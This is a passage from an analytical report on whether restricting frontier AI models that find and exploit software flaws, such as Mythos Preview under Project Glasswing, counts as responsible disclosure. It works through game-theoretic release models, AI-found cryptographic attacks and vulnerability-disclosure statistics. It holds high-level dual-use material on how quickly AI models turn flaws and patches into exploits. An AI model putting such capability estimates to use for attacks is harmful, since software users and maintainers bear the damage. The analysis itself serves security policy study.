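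Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes a software flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Much AI misuse has no such remedy. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

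Models such as Mythos partly weaken this argument, since they attack programs, which programmers can patch. But they also strengthen it, because using a model that both finds a flaw and writes the exploit takes little skill. Far more people could use it than could find the flaws themselves. Each patch also fixes only one flaw, while the model may find thousands. The framework can still justify restricting such a model without assuming that a fix for its abilities exists.

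### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim that restricted release is responsible disclosure needs five premises:

1. Early private knowledge helps defenders.
2. A fix exists.
3. The fix makes later release safe.
4. Whoever holds the secret does not profit from keeping it.
5. Known rules bind the holder, including a rule about when the secrecy ends.

The OpenBSD flaw comes close to meeting all of these premises. The developers learned of it first and added one check, and publishing the flaw then posed little danger to anyone who had installed the patch. Most of the premises are much harder to defend when applied to the model that found the flaw.

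### Early knowledge, and who gets it

Early access helps defenders. A browser maker that gets the model before attackers do can search its own code and fix the flaws it finds. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, describes Anthropic's decision as close to the "responsible disclosure" that people in the field had wanted for years.

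The obvious people to tell first about a flaw in OpenBSD are its developers, but a model that can search any program concerns everyone who maintains software, so the model's developer has to choose whom to help. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the largest vendors, because language models do best on widely used code of the kind they saw in training. They worried about medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks. Mythos would probably be weaker on such systems by itself, but an attacker who knew the field could supply what the model lacked. They argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and they wanted academics and specialists in neglected fields to have access.

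Anthropic has since met part of this request by opening its programme to infrastructure operators and individual researchers, though it still decides which of them to accept.

### What would count as a fix

Most individual flaws can be fixed, but fixing all of them is harder. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers patch without announcing it and some reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the usual outside check. Even so, Anthropic has reported flaws much faster than maintainers have patched them.

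The model's ability to find flaws has no patch. The nearest equivalent would be to repair every flaw the model could find in every program that matters. That would be an enormous job but perhaps a finite one, until a better model found flaws the first had missed.

Anthropic has tied general release to stronger safeguards, not to patches. PHP's patch stops anyone from exploiting the repaired flaw, whatever tools they have, but Anthropic's filters stop only people using its own models. An attacker with an equally capable model from another company can ignore those filters.

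Filters also leave the restriction in place. Coordinated disclosure eventually gives everyone the details of the flaw, whereas the public got Fable 5 without its most dangerous abilities.

### Who made the hazard and who is paid

Security researchers who report flaws often get public credit, and many companies pay them bounties. The premise about profit is therefore too strict if it excludes every reward, and charging for access does not by itself disqualify Anthropic. Charging also does not prove a bad motive, since a general release would presumably bring in more customers.

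A bigger difference is who created the danger. A researcher who reports a flaw reduces a danger that someone else created. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, existed before Mythos Preview found it. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so it is limiting a danger it created, while selling access to the model.

Anthropic's best reply is that other companies would soon have built similar models anyway, and that a careful company can give defenders time to prepare by getting there first. Shevlane and Dafoe distrusted the same reasoning when researchers used it to justify publishing. If each researcher publishes because someone else soon will, everyone publishes. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Restricting a finished model might well pass that test. But the comparison with disclosure leaves out whether to build the model in the first place, because someone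 who finds a flaw never has to decide whether to create it.

### Who could enforce a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor both know about the flaw and can put pressure on each other. If the vendor delays too long, the finder may publish. When a developer withholds a model, no one else has it, so no one else can release it if the developer waits too long. Anthropic sets its own deadlines for flaws and can change them, as it has just done, but outsiders can still count the days, as VulnCheck did. In May the company gave no date for releasing a Mythos-class model beyond "the near future", and no measure of when its safeguards would be strong enough.

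A rival could end the defenders' head start by releasing an equally capable model. Defenders can't plan for that release as they can for a published deadline, and the rival has no reason to wait until defenders are ready.

Schneier and Lie objected most strongly to this lack of outside control. A private company was deciding alone which parts of critical infrastructure to defend first, and the public lacked the information needed to judge that decision, such as how often the model raised false alarms. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic now publishes some of these figures on its dashboard, but it does so voluntarily and could stop.

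### Two proposals for the missing rules

Researchers had tried to adapt disclosure to AI before Mythos. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for AI developers to warn one another about significant risks in their models and share ways to reduce them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) went further and gave governments the central role.

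They proposed that whoever discovers a dangerous ability in a model, whether its developer or an outside researcher, should report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to act, giving them as much time as possible before the public learned of the ability. In one of their two examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. This is close to what Anthropic did with Glasswing two years later. In the other example, an open-source biological design tool has become noticeably better at designing pathogens. In that case, the process can at most help governments follow developments and gradually build countermeasures.

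The proposal would involve someone outside the company early. It would need new law, since O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It would also need a clearer definition of what to report. A software flaw is a mistake in specific code, but many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of a dual-use capability were too vague. Companies might then report too much, to avoid liability, or too little. None of the seven recommendations would set a date by which a developer must either release a model or explain why it still refuses to.

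Responsible Advanced Access, a proposal published by Aspen Digital on who gets a model first, argues that private decisions about access create three risks. No company knows the technology of every important sector, so some sectors will go unprotected. Excluded firms can't tell whether they were left out because of risk, relevance or relationships, and may lose customers to competitors that have access. Developers may also release capabilities faster than defenders can adapt to them. The proposal calls for public rules that answer five questions. The table shows Anthropic's practice in December 2026 on each question.

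| Question | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Three published tiers, with wide discretion over who gets in |
| What must participants do? | Stay within authorised work; in most cases accept 30 days of stored records; keep access to themselves |
| How does access widen? | Invited partners in April, about 150 more organisations in June, open applications in October |
| Who convenes and coordinates? | Anthropic, with the US government helping to review applicants for the highest tier |
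| Who defines the rules? | Anthropic, which can withdraw access at its sole discretion |

By this measure, Anthropic has made a good part of its process public since April but has kept most of the authority. The five questions don't cover when the restriction must end, even though deadlines gave finders their power over slow vendors.

All four authors work for Comcast, a large US telecommunications company. They would base eligibility mainly on how much harm disrupting an organisation would cause, a test that Comcast would probably pass. They suggest each sector's industry council, among others, as a coordinator, and two of the four help lead committees of the communications council. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but volunteer software projects and small hospitals might want a different test and a different coordinator.

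### Cryptography, where the fix takes years

Deadlines of 30 or 90 days suit software that a vendor can fix with an update. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, takes much longer to replace because both ends of a connection have to support the new method and many devices are hard to update.

One such replacement is already under way. A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could break much of the encryption now in use, so the US standards agency NIST has chosen "post-quantum" methods meant to resist it. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These lattices have extra structure that makes the methods efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

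In November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum attack that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. Three of the papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative that uses lattices without the extra structure.

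The main review came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. An Anthropic employee, Steve Weis, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that its members serve in a personal capacity and that its website did not say whether it had any formal authority. Several members saw the results two weeks before publication.

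The attack is important because the work it requires grows slowly with the size *n* when the number of lattice components stays fixed. In that case it takes roughly *n^(log n)* steps. In the simplest version of that formula, raising *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by only about 131,000, compared with 2^256 for an attack that takes *2^n* steps. But the formula leaves out factors that are enormous in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. The stronger versions of the standards also add components and keep *n* at 256, so the attack's slow growth with *n* does not directly help against them.

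Two weeks gave the reviewers time to check the work, but it was too short to replace a cryptographic standard. Publication was still reasonable, because nobody can use the attack and many more cryptographers can now study it. It carried some risk, since CIRG expected improvements to the attack soon and could not say whether they would threaten real systems. The group advised users to keep moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they could support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that can change methods quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard the companies had tried, information that a report of a single flaw doesn't contain.

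An earlier case fit the usual disclosure pattern better. In June, Anthropic shared an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, with the method's designers. It later published the attack and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. HAWK was only a candidate, so there was little to replace.

Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of findings differently. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased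 models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than with the lattice attack, because these methods protect systems that people use today. The post-quantum standards provide a fix, but publication will be safe only when nearly everyone has switched to them, and they can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. Telling the US government first is also a less obvious choice than telling OpenBSD about a flaw in OpenBSD, since people in every country depend on the same mathematics.

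The partial warning also had drawbacks. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. Without some warning, users would have had no reason to hurry, but the warning also alerted other AI developers that there was something to find. According to Chainguard, a hint of that kind was enough to find the PHP flaw in one night. Finding a weakness in long-studied mathematics is presumably much harder, but two companies have now done it within months, and they do not say whether they found the same one. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they have given no date for publishing what they found.

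## A game model of giving defenders a model first

Coordinated disclosure creates an information gap, because defenders learn of a flaw before attackers do. Restricted release creates a capability gap, in which defenders have more capable AI models than attackers. A hint can be enough for attackers to close an information gap, but they need an equally good model to close a capability gap. AISI describes the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed models.

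Information gaps have become harder to keep. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces public data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The decline is steep, though the data exaggerate the danger of a typical flaw because they leave out flaws that nobody exploited.

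*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that AI developers agree on an early-access window, for example 90 days in which major software makers could use new tools on their own code. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such a window as a mathematical game to work out whether it helps and how long it should last.

### An AI company, a defender and an attacker

The game is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, works out how the others will respond to each choice and commits to one before they act. Here the leader is an AI company with a new model. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a window of up to 48 seven-day rounds, or withhold it from both.

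The defender and the attacker then play a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain equals the damage the defender suffers. Landolt and colleagues find the best play for both sides by working backwards from the last round, when neither side has later rounds to consider. They repeat this for every choice open to the company. The company picks the choice with the highest payoff, which is the defender's result minus a fixed amount for each round in which the company keeps the model from the attacker.

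### The race over one flaw

The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once the patch is out, even an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can derive an exploit from the patch.

Each player attempts one step per round. The attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model, and after a failure the player can try again in the next round. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds. That leaves five probabilities, shown here with estimates for two of Anthropic's models.

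| Step | Who takes it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from the patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An attacker with a working exploit does damage *d(1 − c)* in each round of attack, where *d* is the damage when no user has the patch and *c* is the share of users who have installed it. Before the patch ships, *c* is zero. If it ships in round *r*, then *c = ρ(t − r)* in a later round *t*, up to a maximum of 1. Landolt and colleagues set *ρ* at 0.11, so everyone has the patch about nine rounds after it ships. They based this on an industry figure that software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a known flaw. In this game, a better AI model does not speed up installation.

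### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. If *p* is 0.2 for every uncertain step, each takes an average of five rounds. The defender then needs 16 rounds on average, 15 for three uncertain steps and one for shipping, while the attacker needs 10 for two uncertain steps. The table compares this case with two others. Its damage figures assume that every step takes exactly its average time, that *d* is 1, and that a ninth of users install the patch each round. They exclude exploits derived from the patch.

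| Defender's probability | Attacker's probability | Rounds to ship the patch | Rounds to a working exploit | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |

In the first case, the attacker strikes unprotected users for six rounds, 11 to 16, and does another 4 units of damage while users install the patch. Giving both sides a better model shortens those six rounds to three, but the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender gets the better model, the patch ships first, and nearly half of users have it by the first attack.

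The attacker can also turn the patch into an exploit. If the attacker in the third case always does this within one round of the patch's release, attacks begin in round 9 and the damage rises from 1.7 to 3.1, still less than half the damage when both sides have the better model. All of that damage falls on users who have not yet installed the patch, so faster installation would reduce it but a longer window would not. In the full game, the attacker stops using patches to build exploits once all users install a patch within about two rounds.

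In this example, giving both sides a better model helps the defender somewhat, but in the estimates for real models it helps the attacker more. If both sides have Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 11.7 rounds on average and the defender 13.2. If both have Mythos Preview, they need 7.1 and 10.2, so the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 rounds to 3.1. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender finishes about 1.5 rounds ahead.

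The defender's longer list of steps, to which Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage, explains only part of it. With their estimates for GPT-4o, the oldest model they considered, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 rounds despite having more steps, while the attacker would need 39. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given round rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly tripled. A future model that improved mainly at patching could help defenders even if everyone received it at once.

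### What the full game recommends

The full calculation allows for chance, for two flaws at a time, and for players who choose which flaw to work on. It measures the defender's welfare as a negative number, where −1 is roughly the damage from one round of attacks on completely unprotected users. Welfare is −13.79 when both sides have GPT-4o. Giving both sides Mythos Preview barely improves it, to −13.22, and makes attacks more frequent. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Welfare improves to −9.47 when the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6.

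The best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, which is most of the gain from a permanent gap. With only one flaw in the game, the best window is 12 rounds. Since adding a second flaw doubles the best window, and Anthropic's programme deals with thousands of flaws, 168 days is a poor guide to how long a real window should be. Landolt and colleagues present the figure as support for the strategy, not as a precise duration.

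### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities that a model will find a given flaw in a given week are estimates, because nobody can observe them directly. They come from a method in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which adapts the Delphi studies that RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* replaces the experts with language models playing different roles. For the release game, the panel was five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including one playing a malware analyst and one playing a compliance officer. They received benchmark results and the developers' own reports on each AI model.

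Lorenz and Fritz had tested the method by hiding one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that such panels can predict benchmark scores, but weaker evidence for their estimates in the release game. There, the panel had to convert scores on whole tasks into weekly chances of completing single steps, and nobody has real figures to check the answers against.

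One of the panel's answers, that Mythos Preview had a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, can be compared with an experiment. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), the model produced working exploits for eight of 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine within about 12 hours. The experiment used the engine without the rest of the browser, so an attack on real users would take more work, but the panel's estimate still looks low. The error may not matter much, because the game's results depend least on this probability and most on the chances of writing and testing a patch.

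Landolt and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the panel's estimates by drawing new probabilities at random around the averages, with a spread that matched the panellists' disagreement. They solved the game 150 times for each step from one AI model to the next.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a window was best | Median window, in rounds | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
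| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 | 23% |

Early access for defenders was therefore the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. This range is not the probability that early access is right in practice, because the draws varied only the AI models' capabilities, not the rules of the game or the cost of delay. They also probably varied the capabilities too little. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement within a panel understates the real uncertainty, and that replacing the underlying language model changed the estimates about twice as much as changing a panellist's role. All five panellists ran on GPT-5.1, so a mistake they shared would hardly show up as disagreement.

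### The cost of delay and the missing option

Landolt and colleagues set the cost of delay at 0.05 per round, a twentieth of the damage from one round of attacks on unprotected users. They had no public data for this value. They tried a range of values and chose one from the part of the range where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. That choice makes it less surprising that most draws favoured a window. For the Mythos release, however, they report that some window remained best at every value they examined.

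With the cost of delay set at 0.05 per round, a 24-round window costs 1.2 and brings a benefit of 3.48. If each round cost more than about 0.145, the same window would be worse than immediate release, though a company could still choose a shorter one.

The payoff also assumes that the company cares about all the damage defenders suffer. A real company, like the software vendor in Arora and colleagues' disclosure model, bears only part of that damage, so it might end the window too early. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an incentive to restrict a model for longer than is good for society, because selling restricted access earns revenue and makes customers dependent on the company whether or not the restriction improves security.

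The company in the game also cannot release a model publicly with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If safeguards work, the public gets most of a model's benefits early while attackers still lack its most dangerous abilities. Leaving out this option may make a window look better than it would if the game included it. Landolt and colleagues list safeguards among the extensions they would like to add.

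### A defender who sees everything

Both players in the game can see all of the other's moves. The defender knows when an attacker has found a flaw, so it can work on the most urgent flaws first or time a patch so that it reveals less. Real defenders often don't know that an attack is under way. *HackAttack* (2015) criticised earlier security games for assuming that defenders always detect attacks, and *CyGym* (2025) models an attacker whose zero-days are hidden from the defender.

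Landolt and colleagues concede that assuming full visibility overstates the defender's strength, but argue that it does not change the best release decision. They may be right, since the defender has the same advantage under public release. The assumption probably understates all the losses without clearly favouring restriction, but they did not solve a version with hidden moves to confirm this.

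### One defender, and few flaws

The game has a single defender, who maintains all the software and always receives the new model first. In reality, many maintainers don't get early access. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organisations that need it most.

In the simplified example, suppose the window lasts longer than the race. Software whose maintainers have the better model then suffers 1.7 units of damage, and software whose maintainers were left out suffers 10. Under public release, both would suffer 7. The window therefore reduces total damage only if the admitted maintainers look after more than 36% of the software, weighted by how much damage an attack on it would do.

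This objection is much weaker under the panel's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Maintainers left out face an attacker who also has only Opus 4.6 and leads by 1.5 rounds. Under public release, the attacker would lead by 3.1 rounds. These maintainers are slightly better off without access, as long as attackers don't have it either.

The game also never contains more than three flaws, because the number of situations to calculate grows too fast as flaws are added. A defender with a better model can therefore nearly always turn its extra speed into patches. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) points out that when usable reports arrive faster than people can fix the flaws, backlogs grow and systems stay exposed for longer. This already seems to be happening with the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Leaving out the backlog biases the game towards restriction,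 because early access only helps if patches ship before it ends.

### No leak and no rival

The assumption that most favours restriction is that the attacker cannot get the new capability until the company releases it. This means assuming that nobody steals the model, no vetted user passes on access, and no other developer builds an equal one.

Commey drops this assumption in a competing model. Attackers obtain a substitute at a random time, at an average rate of *λ* per year, and the chosen defenders put their protection in place at an average rate of *μ* per year. A window of *τ* years succeeds if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The probability of this is

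*μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

In Commey's example, it takes defenders an average of two years to finish and attackers an average of three months to get a substitute. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time. Making it longer barely helps, because attackers usually have a substitute long before the defenders finish.

Recent evidence suggests a longer head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If attackers needed six and a half months on average, and defenders needed the 63 days that Landolt and colleagues use for installation, a 168-day window would succeed about 74% of the time. If defenders also needed six and a half months, the figure would fall to 41%. These are rough illustrations, because some attackers may steal or rent a capable model sooner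 and others may lack the hardware to run one.

A rival may also decide for itself how long to wait. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of that open-weight model, GLM-5.3, said in August that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A defender-first window was best in 31.3% of them, and immediate open-weight release with safeguards in 43.6%. Permanent restriction was best in 18.3%, mostly where many low-skilled attackers would misuse a public model and skilled ones were slow to find a substitute. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of the assumptions. They can't be compared directly with the 80% to 95% from Landolt and colleagues, because the company has different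 choices in the two studies. But they show that the case for a window is much weaker once attackers can get the capability elsewhere.

The panel estimates that if attackers obtain a model as good as Mythos Preview during the window, they need 7.1 rounds on average. Admitted defenders need 10.2, the same as under public release, so the window no longer gives them any advantage. Maintainers who were left out and still use Opus 4.6 need 13.2, about six more than the attackers. That gap is twice what it would be if the company had released the model to everyone.

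## What happened to software security under Project Glasswing

Landolt and colleagues calculated what defenders could gain from having a model first. By autumn 2026, some defenders had used Mythos Preview to find and fix many more flaws than before, but nobody has shown that attacks on their products became rarer.

The most detailed evidence comes from public vulnerability records. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses them to compare 13 firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. The 13 are the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May.

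### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk counted the flaws published each month in every firm's products. His main source was the CVE catalogue, which gives each published flaw an identifier, and he added entries from China's national database. He used difference-in-differences, comparing growth in disclosures at the 13 firms with growth at firms without access, because AI tools were improving for everyone and a simple before-and-after count would mislead.

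Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese-controlled companies throughout, so none could join later. The terms also barred Russian firms, but the sample included only nine, which added just ten flaws. As a check, he used 26 large non-Chinese firms, including security vendors, chipmakers and banks. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

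The main estimate comes from the equation

*log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access*

where *N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, *α* is that firm's usual level and *δ* is whatever moved all firms in that month. *Access* is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 119% relative to the Chinese firms. The 13 firms had published an average of 29 flaws a month each, so the increase comes to about 36 more per firm per month.

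| Comparison | Period | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms Mosk identified by name | Same | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for faster growth at Glasswing firms | January 2024 to September 2026 | 99% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch came a year earlier | October 2024 to September 2025 | None |

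Adding 1 to *N* lets Mosk include months without disclosures, but it also understates growth at small firms. The average Chinese firm published less than one flaw a month, so this could exaggerate the difference. A second method without that drawback gives a larger increase, to about three times the earlier level.

China's disclosure rules are a less serious problem for the comparison than they first appear. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, so their steady effect cancels out. Only a change around April 2026 would distort the comparison, and Mosk found no sign of one. Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after the launch.

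The effect of Mythos Preview is harder to separate from that of other American AI tools. OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic's announcement, and Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either. Mosk still found an effect after allowing for Anthropic's earlier public models, but the comparison with Chinese firms may include some of the benefit of OpenAI's models. The 26 large non-Chinese firms could use the public American models, so the 40% is a better measure of what Mythos itself added, though it is less certain and covers only the first two months. Some of the 26 may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April, in which case 40% is too low.

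Anthropic also picked as its partners firms whose software much of the economy depends on, and most of them have large security teams. A hospital or a volunteer project may not be able to match their results with the same model.

### Who found the extra flaws

Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times their earlier level, an increase of 23 per firm per month. Mosk defines "high impact" broadly, as anything above the median for potential damage. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled.

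A vendor usually reserves a catalogue number when it confirms a flaw and publishes the entry later. For Glasswing firms, the median time between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, so they do not seem to have been clearing out old reports.

The best evidence that Mythos Preview itself made a difference is that the average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 to 32 internally found flaws a month. But internal finds account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures, or two fifths if flaws without a credited finder count as internal. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, but some may have used public AI models, or the publicity may have drawn them to these products. Part of the 119% increase may therefore have little to do with restricted access.

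The research group Epoch AI found a similar jump in high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large technology firms, as Mosk notes. The count supports the finding that disclosures rose, but it does not show how much of the rise came from Mythos.

### Were fixes slower?

Doubling the number of known flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. To test this, Mosk used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Before the launch, Glasswing vendors fixed 28% of these flaws within 90 days. Afterwards they were no slower, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package the fixes for users.

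These measures include only flaws that somebody fixed and published. Suppose a vendor can fix 60 flaws a month, each in two weeks, and a new model finds 200 a month. The published flaws will still have a repair time of two weeks, while the backlog, which the data omit, grows by 140 a month. Flaws from the Zero Day Initiative are a better test because outsiders supply them, but a vendor may fix those first because the outsiders can publish them.

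Mosk acknowledges that such a queue may exist. His estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. The gap overstates the size of the queue, because Anthropic's figure covers about 50 partners, and companies can often fix flaws in their own online services without publishing anything.

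### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Mosk used two catalogues of flaws exploited in real attacks, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and from VulnCheck, to see how attackers responded to the extra disclosures. The table shows how the exploited share of Glasswing firms' flaws changed relative to each comparison group.

| Exploited | Comparison group | Share before launch | Change, in percentage points | Clear of chance at the 5% level? |
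|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | Chinese firms | 1.4% | −0.9 | Yes |
| Within three months | Chinese firms | 1.7% | −0.8 | No |
| Before or on the day of publication | Chinese firms | 1.2% | −0.8 | Yes |
| Within one month | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.6% | −0.6 | No |
| Within three months | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.9% | −1.2 | Yes |
| Before or on the day of publication | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.4% | −0.9 | Yes |

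A fall of 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% is a drop of about two thirds. But the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. At 29 disclosures each, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, and the 6.5 that attackers used were 1.7% of that. If the firms publish another 470 flaws a month that no attacker uses, the share falls to 0.8%, even though no attacks have been prevented.

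The falling share does show that attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. Together with the constant number, it also suggests that publishing them did not set off the wave of attacks that Rescorla feared from disclosure. Attackers had exploit code to work with. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A widely used scoring system also rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as the earlier ones.

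A lower share of zero-days among disclosed flaws does not show that defenders found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Scanning code finds flaws nobody has noticed, whereas many zero-days become public because someone detects an attack, so more scanning lowers the share almost automatically. If the programme had prevented attacks, the number of zero-days should eventually have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month.

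Six months may be too short to see such a fall, since many of the exploits attackers used in that period probably predate April. The counts are also small. Mosk would have noticed if attacks on these firms had doubled, but he could have missed a smaller rise or fall. In calculations by Landolt and colleagues, early access to Mythos Preview reduced attacks by 23% on average, and Mosk could easily have missed a reduction of that size. The constant number is therefore weak evidence either for or against early access.

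Mosk calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". In the main comparison, attackers had exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. The catalogues also record when an attack became publicly known, which may be long after it began.

Other counts also show that far more flaws have been found than are known to have been exploited. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, about three times the usual number (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*). In September it fixed 974, two of which attackers were already using, and there was no flood of attacks (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 catalogued flaws credited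 to Anthropic, two of them exploited. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but exploitation would also be rare if the defence had worked.

### Independent researchers moved to other code

When a company can search its own code with a better model, outsiders who look for flaws to earn bounties may have fewer left to find. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw published in 2024.

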